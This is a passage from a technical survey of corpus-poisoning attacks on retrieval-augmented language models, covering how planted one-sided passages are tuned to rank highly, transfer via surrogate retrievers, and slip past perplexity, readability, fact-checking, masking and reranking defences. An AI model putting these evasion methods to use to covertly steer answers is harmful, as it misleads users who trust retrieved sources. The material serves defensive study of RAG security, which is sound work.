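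The experiments show that passages can steer answers without being false. In the best-checked case, passages whose claims were all supported by the sources still shifted the answers of five models. The experiments do not show that true passages steer answers better than false ones, because none of them planted false passages that matched the true ones in tone and relevance. BadRAG's hostile passages come closest, but they differed from the articles in too many ways for a fair comparison.

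#### The models' prior views

Xue and colleagues found it easiest to turn answers against TikTok and hardest to turn them against "Chinese". They suggest that this is because TikTok is fairly new, while race has a long history of discussion, so the models had learned less in training about TikTok that could counter the planted passages.

Their own results for favourable passages fit this explanation poorly. If extensive coverage had fixed GPT-4's view of "Chinese", that view should have been hard to move in either direction. But the share of positive answers rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 29 for both Trump and TikTok, which had started higher and had less room to rise. A likelier explanation is that developers train models not to disparage ethnic groups, which would block negative answers but not positive ones. If so, a model's resistance depends on whether the passages are favourable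 or unfavourable as well as on the subject, and subjects without such protection, including most companies and policies, are more exposed.

Wu and Saxena found that without an attack, answers scored about the same as the passages behind them, and they infer that the models added little lean of their own. This holds on average, but opposite leanings on different questions can cancel out. The inference also fits poorly with the *MillStone* finding that models tend towards "pro" before they read any arguments.

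A case from Yang and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell what caused a single answer. The question asked whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter, and the corpus contained planted passages in favour. The model received five passages, one of them planted, and answered in favour. When the researchers rebalanced the selection, the planted passage dropped out, leaving three genuine passages in favour and two against, and the model still answered in favour. This second answer could have come from the model's existing leaning or from the three-to-two majority, but it did not depend on the planted text.

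All three studies compare a corpus with planted passages to one without them, but none reports how the models answer the same questions with no passages at all. That third condition would show whether a planted passage has more effect when it agrees with the model's existing lean than when it contradicts that lean.

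## Experiments with passages written to rank highly

A one-sided passage can affect an answer only if the retriever picks it. Some researchers have studied attackers who write or edit text to rank highly. Their experiments help establish how much an attacker gains from knowing the retriever, and how much of that gain remains if the real system uses a different one.

### What the similarity score gives away

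A passage's similarity score depends only on the passage, the question and the encoder. Someone with a copy of the encoder can therefore work out how a draft will score without touching the target system. To reach the generator, a single planted passage $d$ has to beat $t_k(q)$, the score of the $k$-th best genuine passage for question $q$. Over a set of questions $Q$, the share for which it gets through is

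$$\text{reach}(d)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sim}(q,d)>t_k(q)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With the encoder, an attacker can calculate the left side of the inequality. The right side depends on the competing passages. Suppose the fifth-best genuine passage scores 0.62 for one wording of a question and 0.70 for another. A planted passage that scores 0.65 for both will get through for one wording and miss on the other.

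Attackers often know more about the retriever than this suggests. They may have the exact encoder, because popular retrievers are free to download and, as Xue and colleagues point out, developers can use them directly in the common toolkits for building RAG systems. A system that shows its sources also reveals part of its ranking, since the passages it shows must have ranked above the ones it left out. Because all retrievers do roughly the same job, one retriever's ranking is also a fair guide to another's.

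The experiments differ in how much the attacker knows. An attacker with full access can tune text to the target's own retriever. An attacker with a surrogate tunes text to a different retriever and hopes the result carries over. Some attackers also query the target to make their surrogate more like it, while others never contact it. An attacker with no model at all can still write text that answers the question directly. Yang and colleagues planted passages of this kind.

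### Full access does not guarantee a high rank

BadRAG shows how much the result depends on the retriever even when the attacker has full access. Xue and colleagues tested planted passages on three public retrievers (Contriever, DPR and ANCE) with three standard sets of questions. The table gives the share of questions on the chosen subject for which a planted passage ranked first.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
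|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| ANCE | 61.6% | 16.3% | 63.9% |
| DPR | 13.9% | 22.8% | 21.6% |

For other questions, a planted passage ranked first at most 0.21% of the time, so the attack was well targeted on all three retrievers. But the 98% figure that Xue and colleagues highlight holds only for Contriever. Against DPR, an attacker with the same full access usually failed to get a planted passage ranked first.

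DPR and ANCE were each best at excluding planted passages on the question sets they were trained on, Natural Questions for DPR and MS MARCO for ANCE. A plausible reason is that a retriever gives especially high scores to genuine answers to the kind of question it was trained on, so a planted passage needs a higher score to outrank them. The experiment did not test this explanation. A system is also more likely to encounter a planted passage if it reads further down the ranking. On SQuAD, DPR ranked a planted passage first for 21.6% of questions and in the top fifty for 91.4%.

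*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also reports that success with full access varied substantially between retrievers and datasets.

### What a surrogate adds

Few attackers will know which retriever a commercial system uses. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only ask the system questions and edit a few documents in its corpus. The attacker gets the system to repeat the passages behind its answers, then uses them to train a surrogate retriever to rank passages as the system's retriever does. The attacker then takes existing documents that argue for the desired side and adds short text to each that raises its score on the surrogate.

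The tests used 30 controversial topics from ProCon, a website that lists arguments for and against each topic, and a corpus of about 500,000 documents. The generator read the top three passages, and the attacker edited between three and ten documents, enough in principle to fill all three places. The table compares a surrogate before and after training on the target's results, with Llama 3 as the generator. Success is the share of answers that Chen and colleagues counted as steered to the intended side, averaged here over both directions.

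| Target retriever | Overlap between the trained surrogate's top ten and the target's | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 63% | 42% | 53% |
| Co-Condenser | 62% | 22% | 38% |
| ANCE | 57% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 60% | 23% | 35% |

Training the surrogate raised the success rate against every retriever and in both directions. A surrogate that had learned nothing about the target still achieved well over half of the final success rate, which supports the idea that retrievers rank passages similarly. Some of the success is due to chance. When the researchers put the same questions twice to a system with no edited documents, 7% to 10% of the answers counted as steered. The surrogate for ANCE agreed least with its target but produced the second-highest success rate, so closer imitation did not always mean a stronger attack.

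Chen and colleagues report an average shift in stance of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2. The figures in their table, which cover four retrievers and three generators, average 0.43 and range from 0.23 to 0.70. Their measure has the same name as the one described earlier, average stance variation, but it counts only net movement towards the attacker's side, so it avoids the earlier measure's main weakness.

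The same study shows how well an attacker can do without a model of the retriever. Against Contriever and Llama 3, one-sided documents written by a language model steered 40% of answers when the aim was support and 37% when it was opposition. The surrogate attack steered 53% in both cases, although another table gives 63% for support. Copying the question into the planted text, as the PoisonedRAG attack does, worked about as well or better, at 57% and 67%. The test covered only 30 topics, so a ten-point gap is a difference of three topics, and the ranking of the top methods is uncertain.

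Knowledge of the retriever therefore helped the attacker, though less than one might expect, and copying the question helped as much. But copying is conspicuous, and a simple check for repeated keywords catches most of the resulting texts. In this experiment, a surrogate mainly let the attacker achieve a high rank with text that looked more ordinary.

### From one question to many

Text tuned to a single question may fail when people word it differently or ask about another aspect of the subject. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to change answers across whole topics. They took more than 80 topics from ProCon, had GPT-4o write 40 questions on each in the role of a user, and removed near-duplicates. To make the task hard, the attacker edited the five documents least relevant to the topic on the chosen side. The attacker used a language model to add more of the points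 people ask about, then inserted a short string tuned to a public ranking model.

Gong and colleagues measured ranking success as how often an edited document moved up the list for a question. When the aim was opposition, the rate was 79% on the public model used for tuning. On three retrievers the attacker had not used, it was 52% (Contriever), 46% (ANCE) and 42% (DPR). This measure is generous, because a document that climbs from 400th to 300th still has no effect on the answer. By a stricter measure, the attacker's side gained 45 percentage points in the top three places on the tuning model, to which the attacker had full access. It gained 26 points on Contriever, 20 on ANCE and 19 on DPR.

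The attack also changed the stance of the answers. With Contriever, it raised average stance variation by about 0.25 for both generators tested (Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). With ANCE and DPR, the increase was 0.18 to 0.23. This version of the measure ignores direction, so the net shift towards the attacker's side may have been smaller. All of these figures come from unfamiliar retrievers, so the attack changed answers even though it transferred imperfectly between retrievers.

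A further test measured the two kinds of edit separately and together. The extra content alone raised the attacker's share of the top three by 8 points, the tuned string alone by 17, and both together by 27. The gain increased to 37 points when the edits started from the five most relevant documents, as a real attacker presumably would, instead of the five least relevant.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) broadened the attack again, from questions about a topic to questions on related subjects. For instance, someone who wanted people to believe that AI stocks are in a bubble could influence answers about Microsoft shares, returns on investment or the dot-com crash, without changing answers about the bubble itself. The campaign would then be harder to spot for anyone who checked only those direct answers. The study covered 5,843 questions on 40 topics, an average of 146 per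 topic. The attacker could plant only ten documents per topic and had no contact with the target system, relying instead on a surrogate retriever and a surrogate generator. The target system read the top five passages.

In this study, ranking success means that at least one planted document reached the top five, a much stricter standard than moving up the list. The researchers also retested the Topic-FlipRAG method under the same conditions.

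| Target retriever | Questions that drew a planted document: DiscourseFlip | The same: Topic-FlipRAG | Answers that moved the intended way: DiscourseFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39–44% | 20–24% | 27–33% |
| DPR | 21–23% | 5–8% | 14–18% |
| Qwen-Embedding | 13–16% | about 1% | 12–14% |

The last column overstates the effect, because some answers change for other reasons. With Qwen-Embedding, the Topic-FlipRAG documents reached the top five for only about 1% of questions, yet 5% to 6% of answers moved the intended way. The net shift was close to zero, so about as many answers must have moved the other way, and most of the movement was probably noise. After subtracting this noise, DiscourseFlip affected about 8% of answers with that retriever. This effect is modest, but DiscourseFlip used only ten documents to cover well over a hundred questions.

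The choice of generators also limits the findings. Both were small, open "abliterated" models, which had been modified to remove their trained tendency to refuse. Such models may take a side more readily than the ones most people use.

On the political topics, DiscourseFlip's planted documents reached the top five for 33% of questions. They still did so for 16% when the attacker skipped the edits meant to improve ranking, so some of their reach came from relevance alone. In another test, increasing the number of passages the generator read from one to nine raised the share of questions with a planted document from 17% to 42%, but the shift in answers peaked at seven passages. Having the generator read more passages is therefore not a dependable defence.

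### Why success falls on unfamiliar retrievers

A tuned string exploits quirks in how one encoder turns words into numbers. An odd combination of words may push an embedding close to a question in one encoder but far from it in another, because the second encoder learned from different data. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) notes that each encoder also splits text into tokens in its own way, so a string tuned as one sequence of tokens may become a different sequence in another encoder. Text that is about the question should transfer better between encoders, because every useful retriever has to recognise relevance.

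Gong and colleagues' comparisons for Topic-FlipRAG fit this account. The table gives the ranking success of three methods when the aim was to promote opposition.

| Method | Model used for tuning | Contriever | ANCE | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned string only ("Collision") | 48% | 21% | 19% | 17% |
| Extra content and tuned string (Topic-FlipRAG) | 79% | 52% | 46% | 42% |
| Question copied into the text (PoisonedRAG) | 40% | 26% | 34% | 31% |

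On unfamiliar retrievers, the string alone kept 35% to 44% of its success, the mixed method kept 53% to 65%, and the copied question kept 64% to 86%. The copied question was never tuned to the public model, so its drop reflects differences between the retrievers.

Other studies disagree about how well tuned text transfers to retrievers it was not tuned for. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), a replication of an early method, found that the method's texts did not transfer. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* reports transfer mainly within families of related models, and more of it when the attacker knows the subject of the questions. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its attack as transferable, though its texts are nonsensical and a reader would notice them. The results probably differ mainly because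 the methods do, since "tuned text" covers everything from strings of gibberish to lightly edited arguments.

Hiding the retriever's inner workings may not be enough to protect it. *TROPT* (2026) describes attacks on an open encoder and on one that OpenAI offers only as an online service, with success rates of 72% to 76%. An attacker who can submit text to such a service and see the embedding can tune a passage by trial and error.

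Some retrievers are harder to manipulate than others. In the DiscourseFlip tests, all three retrievers ranked the same corpus, so the gap between 39–44% for BGE and 13–16% for Qwen-Embedding must come from the retrievers and how well they matched the surrogate. Chen and colleagues also found Qwen3-Embedding difficult to manipulate. Their edits raised the attacker's share of the top three by 11 to 16 points, compared with 37 for Contriever. DPR, which dates from 2020, resisted manipulation better than the more recent BGE, so newer retrievers are not necessarily safer.

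### When the system cuts up the text

Splitting documents into chunks can separate a tuned string from the argument it was meant to promote. The string may then raise the ranking of a chunk with little content, but not of the chunk that contains the argument. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier studies overestimated how well their attacks work by testing them on documents too short to need splitting.

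The attacker in this experiment could not query the target system, and trained a small language model to write texts of about 30 words. Training rewarded the model when three surrogate retrievers scored a text highly and when the text swayed a surrogate generator. It also rewarded texts that still worked after being cut in two or when the question was reworded. The target system used chunks of 128 tokens and read the top three.

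When Qwen3-8B was the target generator, 6% of its answers to ProCon questions were negative before the attack. Confundo raised this to 60% with one short text per question. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG reached at most 10% on the same system, and the pattern was similar with Llama 3.

The test favoured Confundo because it measured negative sentiment, and Hu and colleagues had trained their text-writing model with a sentiment classifier (a different one from the judge). The two older methods aim at stance, so they may have produced answers that opposed the proposition calmly, which the test would not have counted. Their poor results are therefore only partly evidence that chunking defeats them.

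The target's retriever was also one of the three surrogates, so the attacker effectively had full access to it without knowing. This is realistic if the target uses a popular public model, but otherwise it makes the attack look more effective than it would be. Hu and colleagues also tested retrievers from outside the set, including one that matches keywords instead of embeddings, and these retrieved the planted texts almost every time. But those tests were about false answers to factual questions, such as which team has the ball in a Harry Potter story. A text that repeats the wording of such a question has an advantage with any retriever, and it isn't clear that an argument on a disputed issue would do as well.

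These experiments also differ from covert bias in the strict sense because none of the attacks in FlippedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG, DiscourseFlip or Confundo requires the planted text to be true. The FlippedRAG attacker started from published arguments, but in the other three, a language model wrote or rewrote the text to rank well and persuade, which could easily encourage exaggeration.

### What commercial search would add

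In all of these experiments, researchers put the planted text directly into a corpus and let a retriever rank it by similarity. A commercial search engine may also consider which sites link to a page, how recent it is and how reputable its source is. A writer can't give a source a long-standing good reputation by rewording a page.

DiscourseFlip comes closest to the real web. Gong and colleagues built their corpus from the top 100 passages that the Brave search engine returned for each question, so the planted documents competed with text that a real engine had ranked highly. But the study measured only how the planted documents competed for the top five. On the live web, a new page would first have to reach Brave's top 100.

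In March 2025, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, with web search on, to reproduce the text it had retrieved, and it did so word for word. An attacker could therefore have collected text this way to train a surrogate for ChatGPT's search. The researchers did not build such a surrogate or plant anything for ChatGPT to find. A surrogate trained only on the text of passages might poorly predict a ranking that also depends on links and reputation.

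Some of these other signals could help an attacker. A comment on a well-known forum or an edit to Wikipedia benefits from the site's reputation, and a preference for recent pages could help a new page about a subject in the news. A page on a little-known subject may have hardly any competition, as the BBC journalist's invented hot dog contest showed. On a long-running controversy, however, a planted page would have to displace established newspapers, charities and encyclopedias that have written about it for years. None of these studies measured how often a well-tuned page from an unknown site could displace such sources.

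## Tests of perplexity filters, word lists, fact-checkers and reranking

A planted passage that ranks highly still has to get past any check the system makes before the generator reads it. The simplest checks cover one passage or question at a time. Each relies on a particular signal, such as odd wording, insults or a false claim, and can only remove planted text that has it. Researchers have mostly tested these checks on text written to produce false answers, so some of the conclusions below about covert bias are inferences.

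### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a passage $d$ with $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose the four tokens of a short phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, its fourth root is about 0.224, and the perplexity is 1/0.224, or about 4.5. If the third token were a strange word with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 25.

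A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold, which the operator chooses based on ordinary text. In *SilentRetrieval*, ordinary Wikipedia passages had an average perplexity of 28.4, measured with GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and 95% scored below 48.6. A threshold of 50 would therefore remove slightly fewer than 5% of ordinary passages. If these wrongful removals were independent, about 23% of questions with five ordinary passages would lose at least one of them.

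A perplexity filter works best on crudely altered text. Gong and colleagues compared the perplexity of original ProCon documents with that of documents altered by several attacks, including their own Topic-FlipRAG. Documents altered by the Collision method, which adds only a tuned string, stood out most. Those altered by Topic-FlipRAG closely resembled the originals, and those from PoisonedRAG hardly differed from them. Because the distributions overlapped, a strict threshold would remove many genuine documents and a loose one would miss most of the altered ones. Gong and colleagues plotted the distributions but did not give detection rates, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

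Topic-FlipRAG also adds a tuned string, but its documents may have passed partly because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. Suppose a string of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, is followed by fluent text that has a perplexity of 28 on its own. The whole passage has a perplexity of about 199 if the fluent text is 20 tokens long, but about 38 if it is 190 tokens long, which is below the threshold of 50. Xue and colleagues gave the same explanation when GPT-2 could not separate their BadRAG passages from ordinary ones.

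#### What a high AUC leaves out

*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* is more favourable to the filter, reporting that planted text from earlier attacks often differs so sharply from ordinary text that a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of 0.9 or more. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen planted passage higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

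A filter with a good AUC may still catch little at a usable threshold. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set a GPT-2 filter to remove only the most surprising 1% of a sample of ordinary passages. They tested it on the passages released with PoisonedRAG for general questions, and on passages they generated from the same attack's template for three specialist subjects.

| Subject of the corpus | Missed at the filter's own threshold | Missed when 5% of ordinary passages are removed |
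|---|---|---|
| General questions (original PoisonedRAG text) | 100% | 81% |
| Medicine | 6% | 5% |
| Finance | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 55% | 39% |

The AUC for the general questions was 0.773, so a planted passage was usually more surprising than an ordinary one. But the filter caught none of these planted passages at its own threshold, presumably because few of them were as surprising as the oddest genuine text. For medicine, the AUC was 0.993 and the filter caught nearly all the planted passages. The attack was nominally the same in every row, so the detection rate in one corpus is a poor guide to the rate in another. The filter also added about half a second per question on a desktop computer without a graphics card.

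#### Text written to be fluent

Attackers can also account for perplexity. The *SilentRetrieval* attack discards drafts with a perplexity above 50. The study compared the attack's passages with those of three earlier methods, each adapted to plant one passage per question.

| Method | Average perplexity | Caught by a perplexity threshold of 50 | Caught by GPT-4 acting as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
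| Early method using tuned tokens | 847 | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 413 | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| GASLITE | 38.6 | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 8.7% | 14.2% |

The high figure for PoisonedRAG conflicts with the results from Gong and colleagues, probably because PoisonedRAG has two versions. One puts the question in front of fluent text, and the other tunes the wording to the retriever, which makes the text less natural.

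Making drafts more fluent reduced the attack's success fairly little. Lowering the perplexity limit on drafts from 50 to 30 cut the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the top ten from 84.6% to 76.3%. Lowering the filter's threshold to 30 would remove a large share of genuine passages, since their average perplexity is 28.4.

People also found the fluent passages hard to spot. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 150 documents of each kind for suspiciousness. They flagged 83.3% of the documents from the early method, 56.7% from PoisonedRAG, 14.7% from SilentRetrieval and 7.3% of the ordinary ones. The difference between 22 flagged SilentRetrieval documents and 11 ordinary ones is suggestive but could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). The SilentRetrieval passages contained false claims, which may have led annotators to flag some of them.

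A filter can check readability as well as perplexity. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) found that some text with normal perplexity still reads as nonsense, such as text that repeats a brand name in almost every phrase. The researchers had GPT-4o rate readability from 0 to 5 and rejected anything below 2, a cut-off that would remove about 3% of ordinary documents. This filter caught 81.8% of the passages from an earlier method called BEAST, compared with 40.0% for a perplexity filter. Of the researchers' own passages, which they had optimised for readability, the perplexity filter caught 13.3% and the readability filter caught none.

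These passages are not covertly biased. The ones meant to change opinions openly instruct the model to say it loves or hates a product, so a detector for hidden commands might catch them. But the result matters for covert bias because an attacker who asks a language model for an ordinary argument has an easier task. The argument contains no tuned string or command to disguise, so a fluency or readability test has nothing unusual to detect.

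### Copied questions and unusual lengths

Some filters that appear to detect planted text in general depend on a quirk of the test passages. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that question, the retriever still picked 93% of the passages for their intended questions.

They then tested their own implementation of RAGuard, a published filter that compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and checks for unusual similarity to the question. It missed 19% of the passages with the question attached and 76% of those without it. In both cases, it wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary passages. A much simpler test, based mainly on whether a passage contains the question word for word, caught every passage with the question attached but only 12% of those without it.

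Length can be just as misleading. In their medical corpus, the planted passages were so much shorter than the genuine ones that word count alone separated the two perfectly. Such cues were common in the 21 earlier published evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed. At least 8 used planted text containing the question, and another 5 used text with telltale lengths or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many ordinary passages the filter removed at the threshold it used.

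Neither cue would help much against text about a controversy as a whole. In a sample of 45 texts released with Topic-FlipRAG, only 2% contained a question word for word, and their lengths were normal for the corpus. Yang and colleagues' one-sided passages had the same median length as the genuine arguments. Wu and Saxena planted passages among long Wikipedia pages, so a length filter might have done well in their tests, but only by detecting a difference in format that an attacker could remove by writing a longer page.

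### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

A word list flags passages that contain particular insults, slurs or obscenities. A toxicity classifier is trained on text that people have labelled abusive or acceptable, so it can also recognise hostile phrasing that contains no listed word. Both are useful against abusive text, though BadRAG's openly hostile passages had little effect on answers.

These filters score a passage's vocabulary, but its stance depends largely on which facts the writer includes, and omitted facts cannot affect the score. Even strong language doesn't necessarily make a one-sided passage easier to filter out. Some of Yang and colleagues' passages used the word "disaster", but a filter that banned such words would also remove a great deal of ordinary political writing.

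No published study appears to have run a word list or toxicity classifier on true but one-sided passages and reported how many it caught, so the available evidence is indirect. Wu and Saxena count a planted passage as successful only if it contains no profanity. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the generator's answers content moderation blocked, but not how many planted passages. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), a study of attacks on systems whose inner workings are hidden, states that its documents pass content filters because they contain nothing obviously malicious. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is not a measured detection rate. The argument against these filters is therefore based mostly on how they work.

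A sentiment classifier would be better suited to the task. Gong and colleagues found that documents edited to oppose a proposition had negative sentiment when the attack controlled their stance, and drifted towards neutral without that control. But genuine documents that oppose a proposition are often negative too, so removing negative passages would suppress one side of the debate and could create the imbalance the filter was meant to prevent.

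A language model could instead judge whether each passage is one-sided. That is the right property to test for, but honest writers often produce one-sided text too. The genuine corpus in Yang and colleagues' experiment consisted largely of arguments for or against a proposition, so this filter would have removed much of it along with the planted passages.

### Fact-checking

Wu and Saxena tested fact-checking directly on covert bias. They split their planted passages and the ordinary passages into sentences and ran them through WikiCheck, an automated tool that compares each sentence with evidence from Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The planted passages took two opposing ends of each debate, and the table lists the two groups separately. The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the averages in the other two rows.

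| | Planted, positive end | Planted, negative end | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without enough information | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| Supported, as a share of the remaining sentences | 73% | 79% | 63% |
| Refuted, as a share of all sentences | 8% | 7% | 11% |

A filter that removed passages with many refuted sentences would tend to remove more genuine text than planted text. This is good evidence that WikiCheck could not have stopped the attack.

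This result is not good evidence that the planted passages were more truthful. WikiCheck relies on Wikipedia, yet it refuted 37% of the sentences it could check in the main experiment's ordinary passages, which also came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia contains errors, but probably not at that rate. Wu and Saxena note that the tool makes mistakes and that some claims are true only in the context of the passage. A sentence such as "the law was repealed two years later" is hard to check without knowing which law it refers to.

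Differences in writing style could also explain the gap. A language model asked for a short argument may produce general, self-contained statements that are easy to match to a source, while a long encyclopedia article has more dates, names and references to earlier sentences. The percentages cover only about three in ten sentences. The tool could not assess the rest, some of which were definitions or descriptions rather than factual claims.

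Even a perfect fact-checker could miss a one-sided passage. Yang and colleagues argue that fact-checking depends on the planted text containing a verifiable error, and a one-sided passage need not contain one.

Fact-checking still limits the attacker to whatever true arguments exist for the chosen side. A reliable checker would therefore protect better on questions that the evidence largely settles, such as whether the HPV vaccine is safe.

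### Embedding length and masked words

Some checks look for signs that an attacker has tuned a passage to the retriever. One of them uses the norm (length) of the passage's embedding vector. Systems that rank by dot product alone multiply the cosine of the angle between the question and passage vectors by the lengths of both. A passage can therefore score highly either by pointing in nearly the same direction as the question or by having a very long vector. If the question's vector has length 1, a passage vector with length 2 and a cosine of 0.6 scores 1.2, while one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9. Text tuned to match many unrelated questions tends to need a long vector, because its vector can't point towards all of them at once.

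Xue and colleagues found that this check could not clearly separate BadRAG's passages from ordinary ones. The passages targeted questions about a single subject, which already had similar embeddings, so the passages' own embeddings did not need to be unusually long. The same should hold for an ordinary argument about a well-known controversy. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the check also does nothing in systems that scale every embedding to length 1. It takes very little computation, but it could remove genuine passages that have long embeddings.

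Another check masks a word in the question with a placeholder, recalculates the similarity scores and looks for a large drop. The scores of BadRAG's passages depended on trigger words, such as a politician's name, so they fell sharply when the trigger was masked. Scores for ordinary questions depended more on the overall meaning and changed less. Xue and colleagues, who proposed this defence, found that masking one word worked for one-word triggers but often failed for two-word triggers. Masking two words at a time fixed this.

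However, the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is, and masking too many words also produces large drops for ordinary questions. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of words masked: a 12-word question has 12 single words to mask but 66 pairs. Covert bias doesn't need a trigger. A passage about the merits of voting machines matches a question about them for the same reason a genuine passage does, so masking should affect both similarly.

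Gong and colleagues instead made three copies of each passage, masked a random share of the tokens in each copy, and averaged the results. Masking should hurt a tuned string more than genuine relevance, which is spread across many words. When they masked less than 30% of the tokens, Topic-FlipRAG's documents still moved up the list for more than 55% of questions, and the attacker's side still gained more than 20 percentage points in the top three. Masking more tokens weakened all the attacks but also harmed normal retrieval. Processing three copies of every passage also takes more computation.

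### Reranking with a second model

In reranking, the retriever picks a set of candidate passages, then a second model reorders them. Text tuned to the retriever may not score as well with the second model. Reranking also improves ordinary search, so many systems may use it regardless of security.

Gong and colleagues used Contriever to retrieve documents and DPR to rerank them. Most attacks became slightly less effective, but Topic-FlipRAG still had a relatively high success rate. PoisonedRAG, which copies the question, was less affected than the others.

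The most detailed figures come from *SilentRetrieval*. Its reranker was a cross-encoder, which reads the question and passage together instead of comparing separate embeddings. Cross-encoders are more precise but too slow to run on a whole corpus. *SilentRetrieval* also tested hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. In the table, "adapted attack" means that the attacker also optimised the text for the same type of reranker.

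| System | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten | Answers giving the attacker's false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| With reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| With reranker, adapted attack | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid retrieval with reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid retrieval with reranker, adapted attack | 71.6% | 44.1% |

The reranker added 120 milliseconds per question, which is short compared with the seconds a model may need to write an answer. Larger rerankers reduced the share in the first column to between 68% and 69% and added 180 to 340 milliseconds. The adapted attack restored a little over half of the effect that the small reranker had removed, but preparing each document took 42 minutes instead of 15. The study did not test adapted attacks on the larger rerankers.

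An attacker may not need to know that a reranker is present. In *The Silent Saboteur*, the attacker trained a surrogate model on the passages the system finally returned, so the surrogate learned the combined effect of the retriever and reranker. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against a keyword retriever with a reranker, though the test used only 50 questions.

*The RAG Paradox* (2025) reports that its own reranking method consistently weakened an attack on factual answers without reducing the system's normal accuracy. Reranking is therefore a sensible precaution against tuned text, though it gives only partial protection.

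There is less reason to expect reranking to help with covert bias. A reranker, like a retriever, scores only relevance. A second model might push down a planted passage that ranked highly because of a tuned string, but a better reranker could move the passage further up if it ranked highly because it answered the question more directly than the genuine pages. None of these tests used passages that people had confirmed to be true but one-sided.

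## Defences that examine the retrieved passages as a set

A set of passages can be one-sided even if each passage is acceptable on its own. Detecting the imbalance requires comparing the passages with one another and with other material on the subject in the corpus.

Evidence of this kind is statistical, so it needs a reasonably large set. If genuine passages are equally likely to take either side, four or more out of five will share a side 37.5% of the time by chance, but 16 or more out of 20 will do so only 1.2% of the time. The two defences designed for one-sided passages, BiasDef and stance balancing, both start from the top 20 candidates, which gives them more to compare and choose from. Even a clear imbalance among 20 passages doesn't prove that anyone planted passages, since one side of a controversy may have written more or answered the question more directly.

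### Methods built for other problems

#### Diversity

Search engines have long had ways to stop a list of results from repeating itself. The best known, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), dates from 1998. It picks passages one at a time. If $R$ is the set of candidates and $S$ the passages already chosen, the next choice is

$$d^*=\underset{d\in R\setminus S}{\arg\max}\Big[\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\text{sim}(d,d_j)\Big]$$

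The first term rewards relevance to the question $q$, and the second penalises similarity to the closest passage already on the list. The constant $\lambda$, usually 0.5, sets the balance between them.

MMR penalises a passage for repeating content, not for repeating a stance. Suppose it has already chosen a passage saying that voting machines count quickly. One remaining candidate says that the machines help blind voters (similarity 0.75 to the question and 0.60 to the chosen passage). Another says that they break down and delay the count (0.70 and 0.65). The candidate about blind voters scores 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.075, and the one about breakdowns scores only 0.025. MMR therefore adds a second passage in favour of the machines, because the opposing passage is less similar to the question and is penalised more for also discussing the speed of the count.

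Yang and colleagues compared MMR with choosing five passages at random from the top 20. They used their highest dose of planted passages, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator. The table shows the average number of planted passages among the five that the generator received, and the resulting stance score.

| Selection | Planted, in favour | Score | Planted, against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
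| Top five | 1.74 | +0.373 | 1.42 | −0.325 |
| Random five | 1.27 | +0.330 | 1.15 | −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.05 | +0.197 | 0.90 | −0.148 |

MMR removed about 40% of the planted passages and about half of the lean, a useful result for a method that does not use stance. But the remaining lean was still clearly different from zero in both directions.

MMR did worse in Wu and Saxena's tests, where the planted passages took up far more of the top five. The passages in their attack are meant to share a stance but differ in evidence, framing and style, partly so that a penalty on repetition will not remove them. They also tested SMART, which selects a set of passages based on their relevance to the question, their similarity to each other, and a language model's estimate of which ones contradict each other.

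In the study, answers shifted on average 8.8 times as far with no defence as with BiasDef, 7.3 times as far with MMR and 6.2 times as far with SMART. MMR therefore prevented roughly a sixth of the shift seen with no defence, and SMART a little under a third. BiasDef also let through about 90% more passages that were both relevant and genuine than either MMR or SMART.

#### Query perturbation

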